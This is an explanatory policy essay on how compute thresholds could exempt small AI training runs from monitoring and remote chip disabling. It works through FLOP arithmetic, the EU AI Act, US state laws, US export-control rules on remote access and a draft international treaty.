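# Exempting small AI computations from monitoring and remote disabling: how a compute threshold could be set and revised

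## What a compute exemption is and how it is measured

A compute exemption frees AI work from some form of official control if the work uses little enough computing power, or "compute". Compute can mean the chips themselves or the number of arithmetic operations they carry out. Governments already use compute thresholds in AI law, mostly to decide which developers must report to a regulator or test their models. Some researchers have proposed systems that would also let an authority monitor AI chips in use, slow them down, or switch them off remotely. The exemption would matter far more in such a system, because anyone above the threshold could lose the use of their machines.

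Suppose a university group trains a small language model on 16 Nvidia H100s, the data-centre chip usually used as the yardstick in this literature. The chips cost about $500,000. The group's country has joined a regime under which an authority can disable AI chips remotely, and a doctoral student has just started a three-week training run. What would assure her that nobody will stop it before it finishes?

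Someone running a small AI computation needs to know where the threshold lies, whether their run is under it, and whether it can change during the run. They also need to know whether being under it protects them from a shutdown or only from paperwork. An official's remark that the authority only cares about big projects would not help them much. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the exclusion of small-scale compute first among its guardrails for this kind of governance, which establishes the principle but does not answer these questions.

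### Remote restriction, in law and on paper

Remote restriction means slowing, limiting or disabling a chip from outside the facility that holds it. An authority could send the chip a signal or withhold a permission that the chip needs to keep working. Many published designs use the second method. The chip holds a cryptographically signed licence that expires, and it slows or stops if no new licence arrives. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated this one "requires R&D", which on his scale means technically plausible but without a working prototype. He thinks the politics are harder than the engineering, because many states will not accept the leverage that remote disabling gives to whoever can shut down other countries' chips. Sastry and colleagues also listed remote enforcement among the options worth exploring,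 but said they disagreed among themselves about which of those options would be desirable.

No known law combines a compute exemption with a power to disable chips remotely, so an exemption from remote disabling exists only in proposals. Export controls can stop a sale, but they don't let the exporting government disable a chip after it ships. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand information, evaluate a model, ask the provider to recall it and impose fines, but these powers apply to companies rather than chips. Cloud providers routinely cut off customers, which has much the same effect as remote disabling for a group that rents its chips, but they can't cut off a group with 16 chips in its own basement.

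### Counting operations

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's older A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

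Real chips never keep up their rated speed, so a usable formula needs one more term. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set it out in this form:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually reach. For language models it usually falls between 20% and 60%, because parts of a chip stand idle while data arrives from memory or an earlier step finishes. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers, and 30 days contain 2,592,000 seconds. At 40% utilisation, one chip therefore gets through

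1 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (2.592 × 10^6) ≈ 1.03 × 10^21 FLOP.

An H100-month is about 10^21 FLOP, so the university's 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a month.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a training run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval or monitoring. The student's chips would reach that total after about 18 days. Her three-week run uses roughly 1.15 × 10^22 FLOP, so she would have needed approval.

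Her run is an estimated 15% over the threshold, but that estimate is uncertain. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same formula and accept estimates accurate to within 30%. With that margin of error, her run could be on either side of the threshold, and a regime that can switch chips off would have to decide whether to treat such runs as exempt.

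The number format matters too. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the group trains in 8-bit and reaches 50% utilisation, the same hardware performs 10^22 FLOP in about a week instead of 18 days. The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally whatever the format, which keeps the total well defined but also means that the number of FLOP in "16 chips for three weeks" depends on how the group trains.

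For language models there is a second way to get the total, and it needs no information about chips. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the pass that makes a prediction costs about two operations per parameter (the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts), and the pass that corrects the parameters costs about twice as much again. Hence

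total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

By this measure, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a model with one billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two, even when the estimator has to guess some inputs. They recommend the chip-based method to regulators, largely because it is simple and lets developers keep their model designs and training data private.

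Rules about hardware, as opposed to training runs, need a measure of speed. One is the H100-equivalent, which expresses any collection of chips as a multiple of the H100's 989 trillion FLOP/s, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For the H100 in 16-bit format, this gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. In 8-bit format, the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP stays about the same and depends little on the format chosen. Under a January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under a set limit can qualify for case-by-case licensing for export to China.

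A cap on speed does not cap total computation, though. Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running all year at 40% utilisation perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twenty times what the same proposal lets a single training run use without approval. The university group could own its chips legally, without monitoring, and still break the training rule by letting one run continue for long enough.

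### What the exemption covers, and how firmly

A developer "below the line" may be exempt from reporting, monitoring or remote restriction, and a rule that grants one of these exemptions need not grant the others. Reporting requires the developer to tell the authority what she is training, while monitoring means that the authority, or an instrument it trusts, observes the chips. If the university kept 64 H100s in one hall, the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would let the student do a small run there without approval, but the hall would have to be a monitored facility, so she would be using chips under observation. Even if she were exempt from both reporting and monitoring, her chips could still be shut down, because a chip that needs a new licence every month needs it for small jobs as well as large ones, unless its designers have provided otherwise.

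Exempting small computations from monitoring is also awkward, because someone has to know that they are small. For rented chips, the cloud provider's billing records show the chip-hours, and Ansari counts such records among the tools that regulators could use today. Someone running their own chips in a basement has no such records. Tamper-resistant meters on the chips could count operations there, but Ansari classes these, like remote disabling, as "requires R&D". That leaves counting the chips, which is imprecise, as the last calculation showed.

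Exemptions also differ in how firmly they bind the authority. Under the weakest kind, a group below the threshold need not file a report or ask for approval, but the authority may keep other powers over it and may lower the threshold the next year. EU law is roughly like this for developers under its training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a model can fall under the stricter rules because it crosses the threshold or because the Commission designates it, so staying below the threshold helps a developer but doesn't guarantee that the stricter rules won't apply.

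A rebuttable presumption is something the law takes as true until evidence shows otherwise. For example, EU law presumes that a model above a compute threshold has "high-impact capabilities", and the provider may contest this. Under an exemption, the law could instead presume that a small computation is low-risk, and the authority would carry the burden of proof. This would protect the student much more if the authority had to rebut the presumption before stopping her run rather than afterwards.

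Lawyers also speak of a safe harbour, a rule that assures anyone who meets a clear condition that a duty or sanction will not apply. Here, the authority cannot argue that a particular run below the threshold is dangerous and so should lose its exemption. A legislature can still repeal a safe harbour. Ordinary legislation is badly suited to creating a guarantee that nobody can withdraw, since one parliament can usually undo what another enacted. Proposals for such a guarantee therefore rely on hardware, with chipmakers building in an amount of computation that the chip will always allow.

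### Why regulators count compute at all

The case for using FLOP as a proxy for risk is largely practical. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, from the design of the model and the amount of data. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost. At the rental prices they assumed in 2024, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. At the same rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $7,000, so a suitable threshold exempts most small organisations without anyone having to define "small organisation". Sastry and colleagues add that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, so a government can find them and restrict access to them.

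Compute has a looser link to danger. More training compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk because none of these three correlations is perfect. Techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. In 2025, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, judged that the link between compute in the main training run and capability had weakened further, as developers gained more from the computation a model does while answering and from data generated by other models.

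Direct tests of capability would be a better guide to risk, but they can only be run once a model exists, so the student can't use them to find out whether she may start. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look and leave the rest alone.

Any such filter can exempt something dangerous. Researchers set MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, to look for toxic compounds instead of safe ones. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. The Institute for Law & AI's article cites the case as a warning that risk does not come only from large models. The filter can also burden something harmless. According to the same article, two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had done so by the time it was published. A threshold at that level would have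 put all of them under regulation, although the article judges that general-purpose models of that size had not yet posed extreme risks.

A higher threshold exempts more harmless work but also risks exempting more dangerous work, so the choice depends on how bad each error would be. Much of the disagreement over numbers comes from different judgments about this. Heim and Koessler hold that a crude measure should have mild consequences, and that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. They had reporting and testing duties in mind. Applied to remote disabling, their reasoning suggests that a FLOP count is a weak basis for disabling chips, though it may be a decent basis for granting an exemption. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they believe that a threshold set too high could lead to human extinction, so they would rather stop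 some harmless work.

There are four main positions on these questions. Some people would set a high legal threshold, so that controls only ever apply to a few very large developers. Others would set a low one as a precaution, and accept that universities and small companies will sometimes have to ask permission. A third group would build a guaranteed minimum exemption into the chips, which no later authority could take away. A fourth rejects the whole arrangement, either because they think compute is too poor a measure of danger to base exemptions on, or because they think nobody should be able to disable computations remotely.

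## The case for a high cut-off that leaves most developers alone

Supporters of a high cut-off want controls to reach only the few developers who train the largest models. They mostly agree that compute is a poor measure of danger, but they think it is good enough for deciding which models to examine, provided that something better determines what the developer must do next.

Heim and Koessler describe a process in which a developer planning a run above the threshold notifies the regulator, then tests the model's capabilities and assesses its risks. The test results determine which safeguards the law requires. Developers below the threshold skip all of these steps. On this view, a threshold gives regulators advance notice of the largest projects and makes the companies behind them spend money on understanding their own models.

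Regulators in other fields use filters like this. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they create. This threshold is meant to save regulators and small platforms unnecessary work, not to mark the point at which a platform becomes dangerous.

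A threshold is more useful if developers can't easily evade it. Heim and Koessler think compute meets this test well, because a developer who uses less of it, with the same design and training method, gets a less capable model, which should also pose less risk. A threshold based on a benchmark score would be easier to evade, since a developer could lower the score without making the model much less capable. Better methods do reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary technical progress rather than evasion. That distinction is fair to developers, but it does little to reassure a regulator concerned about what the model can do.

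A high threshold also places the cost of compliance on organisations that can afford lawyers and safety testers, because training compute tracks cost. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI says a main advantage is that small companies, academic institutions and individual researchers escape this burden. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. According to Heim and Koessler, the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. If that continued, the run of 10^25 FLOP that they priced at $7 million in 2024 would cost about $1.9 million in 2028, and a fixed threshold would start to catch much smaller firms.

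The argument applies only partly to a regime that can switch chips off. Heim and Koessler allow a few precautionary safeguards to depend on compute alone, as long as the regulator can lift them if later tests show they were unnecessary. A temporary hold on a very large run, pending an evaluation, might meet that condition, but permanently disabling the chips would not. Even a hold does some irreversible harm, because the developer loses time and keeps paying for idle machines. Supporters of a high cut-off can reply that few developers would face such a hold, and those few could best afford it.

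Developers below the threshold would still have to obey other laws. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on training compute. An employer that uses a hiring model to discriminate breaks the law whatever the model's size, and copyright, privacy, negligence and criminal law also apply at every size. The Institute for Law & AI suggests, however, that a judge could treat a large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen harm. A developer with a small run might then have an easier defence, but a court would hear it only after the harm had happened.

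### Three places to put the threshold

The Institute for Law & AI sorts proposed thresholds by how they compare with the largest existing models. A threshold at the current frontier covers the most capable models already in use. When its article appeared, this threshold was about 10^25 FLOP and covered GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's openly released Llama 3.1 405B.

A threshold of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP would, at that time, have captured only models larger than any yet deployed. The reason to set it so high is that larger models sometimes gain abilities that smaller ones showed no sign of. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could now perform in about five weeks. A similar jump in the ability to attack computer networks would be harmful. On this reasoning,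 the models that most need examining are those larger than any that people have experience with.

Some researchers argue that these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the underlying improvement is smooth. The Institute for Law & AI responds that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, because a self-driving car either crashes or it doesn't. If that is right, a regulator can't rely on gradual improvement for warning, even if a better measure would have shown that the improvement was gradual.

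The remaining option is a threshold well below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, which hundreds of ordinary models had already passed. The Institute considers such a low threshold unwarranted for general-purpose models and notes that it would burden regulators as well as developers.

A fixed compute threshold falls relative to the largest models as training compute grows. 10^26 FLOP was about five times the training compute of GPT-4, and the compute used to train the largest models was growing roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, it grows fivefold in about 14 months, so new models soon exceed a threshold that was set above every existing one. Unless somebody has the power to raise the figure, a law that fixes 10^26 in its text covers more developers every year, even though nobody decided that it should.

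Legislators can also use several thresholds at once. The proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, as the Institute for Law & AI describes it, would have asked developers of lower-compute models to register and run benchmarks, and required a permit only for higher-compute models. Other proposals add a ceiling above which nobody may train, with narrow exceptions such as a multinational safety consortium. Tiers would suit a regime with remote disabling better than a single threshold would. If stricter measures call for higher thresholds, as Heim and Koessler argue, the threshold for letting an authority stop a run should be far above the threshold for requiring the developer to report it.

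### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk. According to Heim and Koessler, the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware. The provider of a model below that threshold has none of these duties unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk.

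Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider can contest the presumption by arguing in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. A model with a lot of training compute and few dangerous abilities therefore remains regulated until its provider persuades the Commission otherwise.

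Below 10^25 FLOP the presumption no longer applies, but the Commission can still designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A small company with a cheap and popular model could therefore take on the duties of a frontier developer without using anywhere near 10^25 FLOP for training. It could ask the Commission to reassess the designation, but only after six months. That delay is tolerable in a dispute about paperwork, but would be far worse if the company's chips were disabled in the meantime.

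The power to designate follows from the filter argument. If compute is a crude proxy for risk, some dangerous models will fall below any threshold, and a regulator who believes this will want a way to reach them. Legislators are reluctant to promise immunity to everyone below the threshold because they doubt the proxy, which is also why Heim and Koessler are reluctant to impose heavy safeguards on everyone above it.

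Most commercial providers below 10^25 FLOP also have some lighter duties. The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers who release their models under a free and open-source licence do not have to keep the documentation or give information to those companies, unless the model poses systemic risk.

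A small developer then needs to know whether her model counts as general-purpose at all. As an indication, the Commission's 2025 guidelines use a lower threshold of more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, together with an ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, 10^23 FLOP would train a model with one billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. In the guidelines' example, a model that transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP because it performs one narrow task. An unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still qualify.

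The doctoral student's three-week run on 16 H100s comes to about a ninth of 10^23 FLOP, so she would normally have no duties under the general-purpose rules. Her group would need about six months on the same chips to reach 10^23 FLOP. Even then, the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

A company that does sell a general-purpose model is subject to the Commission's strongest powers even if the model is below 10^25 FLOP. Article 93 lets the Commission ask any provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission has less reason to use this power on small models, but the Act doesn't rule it out.

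### Federal and state thresholds in the US

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set its main threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Only companies training a model above it had to tell the government about their training plans, report how they protected the model's weights (the parameters learned in training), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The order also required reports from anyone who owned a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which is about 101,000 H100s at their rated speed.

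The order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the letters of a genome. This was a thousandth of the general threshold, and 16 H100s would pass it in about six months, so a university laboratory could have had to file reports alongside the largest AI companies. The order's drafters were worried about biological weapons, and specialised scientific models need little compute. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose training compute was minimal compared with that of frontier language models.

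A lower threshold for one field can catch some dangerous models that a general threshold misses, but only if officials know in advance which field to worry about and can find out what data a developer used. The Institute for Law & AI adds that some specialised models may need so little compute that no threshold would restrict them in practice. Lowering the threshold further for biology would cover more harmless models and could still miss the dangerous ones.

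President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. BIS had proposed a rule in September 2024 to implement the reporting requirements, and the revocation left that rule's future uncertain. Developers above and below the 10^26 FLOP threshold then had no duties under the order.

Several states have since adopted compute thresholds and combined them with a revenue test. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who develops such a model must publish a transparency report when releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A start-up with little revenue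 that trains a frontier model therefore has fewer duties than a large developer, while a rich company that trains only smaller models has none of these duties.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended in 2026 to use the same two figures. The version the legislature first passed measured a developer's size by its spending on compute. Illinois SB 315 also combines compute with revenue.

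As chips get cheaper and developers with less revenue pass 10^26 FLOP, a revenue test exempts them from the most expensive duties without anyone having to change the compute threshold. The test suits reporting, because large companies can more easily afford it, but it would be a poor fit for remote disabling. A developer's low revenue doesn't make a dangerous training run any safer, so a legislature that wanted to prevent harm would have little reason to exempt the run on that ground.

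These American rules and the EU AI Act exempt small developers from particular duties to report, test or publish. They do not regulate remote disabling, so they give small developers no safe harbour against remote restriction. If California later gave an agency the power to switch off AI chips, SB 53 would not protect a developer below 10^26 FLOP, because it excuses her only from its own requirements, and the new law would need its own exemption.

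### Exempting chips by quantity

US export controls instead base some exemptions on the quantity of hardware. Exporters need a government licence to send advanced AI chips to certain places or for certain uses, but the rules have at times waived the licence for small amounts. Applying such a waiver doesn't require an estimate of how many operations the buyer's training run will take, so a sceptical official has less to check.

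The most generous version was in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule extended licensing worldwide but included an exception for "low processing performance". According to the National Law Review (2026), the exception let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year without a licence, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. That equals 1,700 H100s at 15,824 TPP each.

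Even this exemption covered licensing but not reporting. A JD Supra summary of the rule lists the conditions. The buyer had to certify that it would keep to the terms, and had to tell BIS when it reached its yearly maximum. Only shipments of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 200 H100s, required advance notice to BIS.

The exception had little practical effect, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and says it never did. In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a replacement that would have given fast approval to exports of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, then withdrew it. The National Law Review estimates each chip at 54,000 TPP, so 1,000 chips would total 54 million TPP, twice the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance. But fast approval is weaker than an exemption, since the exporter still has to ask and the government can still refuse.

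The rule now in force, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency is still collecting comments. It deals with companies that rent chips instead of buying them. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on the same chips in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore.

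Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies from listed countries. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips concerned, including chips at other sites that operate in the same pool. A company counts as coming from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The list consists of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

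In H100s, the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

At 40% utilisation, these chips together perform

758 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

They need about 39 days to perform 10^24 FLOP and about 386 days to perform 10^25, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power to pass that threshold in just under 13 months without bringing the data centre over the limit, provided it was the centre's only customer from a listed country. Training in 8-bit format at the same utilisation would take about half as long. The new rule limits how fast such a company can work at one data centre, but not how long it can work there.

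WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and compares it with the Diffusion Rule's allowance, which was more than twice as large. But the earlier allowance covered chips that one customer could acquire each year, so a buyer could accumulate far more than 1,700 over time. The November threshold covers the computing power a data centre supplies to companies from listed countries at a given time, and it doesn't grow from year to year.

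An exporter may still need a licence below 12,000,000 TPP. An older control, from 2023, forbids unlicensed exports of advanced chips "for an entity" from a listed country. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now reads those words to cover any data centre where such an entity remotely uses more than half of the computing power. For example, if a centre with 100 H100s rents 60 of them to a Chinese company, exports to the centre would need a licence, even though those 60 chips amount to less than 950,000 TPP, about 8% of the new threshold.

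BIS maintains that the older control has always meant this, and has told companies that read it more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past data centre arrangements contestable. Either way, a company that thought its business was permitted learned in 2026 that BIS considered it a violation dating back up to three years. Someone relying on an exemption from remote disabling would want better protection against later reinterpretation.

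BIS can also require a licence case by case, by notifying a company that particular items present an unacceptable risk of diversion to the restricted use (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). This resembles the Commission's power to designate models in the EU.

Small buyers in five countries may be worse off than they would have been under the Diffusion Rule. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, and it removes the exception for low processing performance. A supplier will ordinarily need a licence to send 16 H100s to a Brazilian university, even though the order comes to about 2% of 12,000,000 TPP. The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US and the supplier files monthly reports.

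The November rule also covers more of a chip's life than earlier export controls did. If a data centre installs its chips lawfully but starts serving Chinese customers a year later and goes above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the centre's owner or operator needs authorisation. Centres already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

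That sanction is the closest American export law comes to remote restriction. BIS can refuse the data centre new chips and pursue violations, but the rule gives it no way to stop the chips already there. It is uncertain whether BIS has the authority to do even this. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier advised companies that export controls did not cover selling computing capacity, and had supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over remote access. The bill has not become law.

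### Exempting a type of work

The November rule has one exemption from the data centre licence requirement that applies regardless of the number of chips. It covers computing power provided exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show each user. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it exempts these systems because they do not pose the same threat to national security.

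This kind of exemption avoids the most obvious fault of a compute threshold, that it covers large harmless projects. A Chinese retailer could rent 5,000 H100s abroad to rank its products without the data centre needing the licence, but the centre would need one if a Chinese weather service rented 800 of the same chips for forecasting. Nothing suggests that weather forecasts are more dangerous than shopping recommendations. BIS has exempted one use it knows about and considers safe, and other harmless uses would require the licence until BIS exempted them too.

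An exclusion based on use is also harder to check than one based on size. Anyone who can count the chips can tell roughly whether a data centre is below 12,000,000 TPP. To confirm that the same centre only ranks products, an inspector would need to know what the chips are computing, because the same chips can also train a language model. To deal with this, the rule requires that a qualifying system be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and that the party relying on the exclusion file a report with BIS. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) calls the exclusion narrow and warns that other licensing requirements may still apply.

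An authority that could disable AI computations remotely, but promised not to interfere with recommender systems, would have to recognise those systems before it acted. It could trust the operator's report, or it could monitor the workload, in which case the operator would give up some privacy for protection from a shutdown. An exemption based on the number of chips requires less information, which is a large part of its appeal to small developers.

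Ordinary businesses will also struggle to satisfy the definition for long, because it excludes any system that generates new content. Suppose the retailer adds a feature that writes product descriptions and runs it on the same rented chips. The data centre is then no longer providing computing power exclusively for recommendations, so it needs a licence for all 5,000 H100s, however few the new feature uses.

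## The case for a low, precautionary cut-off

Supporters of a low cut-off worry more about missing one dangerous training run than about burdening harmless developers. They think a single unmonitored run could produce a system that nobody can control, and that it would then be too late to correct the threshold. Their most detailed case is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues explain their choice of numbers in notes to the draft and in a companion post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they work.

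### What the draft would allow

The draft treaty allows training runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval or monitoring. For runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, developers must declare the run in advance, obtain approval and train under monitoring. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. People may keep using models that existed before the treaty, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, but they may not give any of these models more than 10^23 FLOP of further training (post-training).

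A separate hardware rule requires any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to sit in a facility that its government has declared to the treaty's technical body, where inspectors monitor how the chips are used. A set with less computing power can also fall under the rule because of its memory or the speed of its network links. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster may have to move it into a bigger facility and work on it remotely.

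The doctoral student with 16 H100s, whose three-week run comes to about 1.15 × 10^22 FLOP, would face a demanding approval process. Her country would have to give the technical body all of her training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present in person where she trains, and either side could refuse permission. They would check that she used only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities. She would probably stop after 18 days instead to stay below 10^22 FLOP, which would in practice be a ceiling for groups like hers.

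A run below the threshold could still be shut down if it uses chips in a declared facility. The draft lists remote deactivation among the verification methods that such facilities may have to accept, so that the treaty's governing council could disable chips when it can't verify compliance. The provision makes no exception for small runs. If the student rented eight H100s in a large data centre for a job of 10^21 FLOP, and the operator then got into a dispute with the inspectors, her job could stop along with everyone else's. The provision wouldn't apply if she used her university's own 16 chips, because they aren't in a declared facility.

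### Why the line is so low

Machine Intelligence Research Institute staff start by claiming that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. "Scaling laws" relate the compute used in training to a model's error at guessing the next piece of text, and developers use them to forecast a large model's performance from experiments on small ones. But a regulator would have to translate that error into real abilities, such as designing a pathogen, and nobody has a reliable way to do so. The forecasts also depend on training methods and data quality staying the same, and both have improved quickly in recent years.

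A threshold based on capability would avoid this guesswork, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer one. But capability tests need a finished model, and by then somebody may have copied or released it. Governments would also have to control how people run the model, which takes more invasive monitoring than limiting training does.

The institute's staff did not think the frontier models of late 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense, but thought they might be close. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI had announced a plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The post compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff an unknown distance away, where the right response is to brake hard.

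Training methods will also improve before any such treaty takes effect, which the post imagines happening one or two years after it was written. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP two years later would achieve what took about 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing. That is more than the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). A threshold that seems well below the frontier when negotiators choose it could therefore permit models better than either by the time the ban applies.

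These reasons all favour a lower threshold. The main reason not to lower it further is to keep ordinary people from breaking a treaty by accident. A hobbyist with a single H100, working in 8-bit format at 50% utilisation, would need about 117 days of continuous training to reach 10^22 FLOP, and few people would do that unknowingly. Scher and colleagues add that models trained at this scale with current methods have so far appeared innocuous.

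These arguments are compatible with more than one threshold. Uncertainty about the danger is a reason to set the limits below the frontier, and concern for hobbyists is a reason not to set them close to zero, but the range between the two spans several powers of ten. Someone who accepted the same premises but was slightly less worried, or trusted the ban on research slightly more, could choose to start monitoring at 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need further study, and the draft lets the treaty's own bodies change them.

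A low cut-off would have precedents in arms control, where treaties have set numerical limits below what already existed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships so tightly that its members had to scrap dozens of large ships. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a ban on "dangerous" ships or tests would, although counting FLOP is harder than measuring a ship's displacement.

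### Why the exemption needs a ban on research

If researchers keep finding better ways to train, the models exempted by a fixed compute threshold will become more capable every year. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a treaty that combines limits on training with restrictions on research. Without the research restrictions, they argue, the treaty would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, until people could train dangerous models on ordinary consumer computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

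The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training methods that spread a run across many unmonitored sites. A division of the technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

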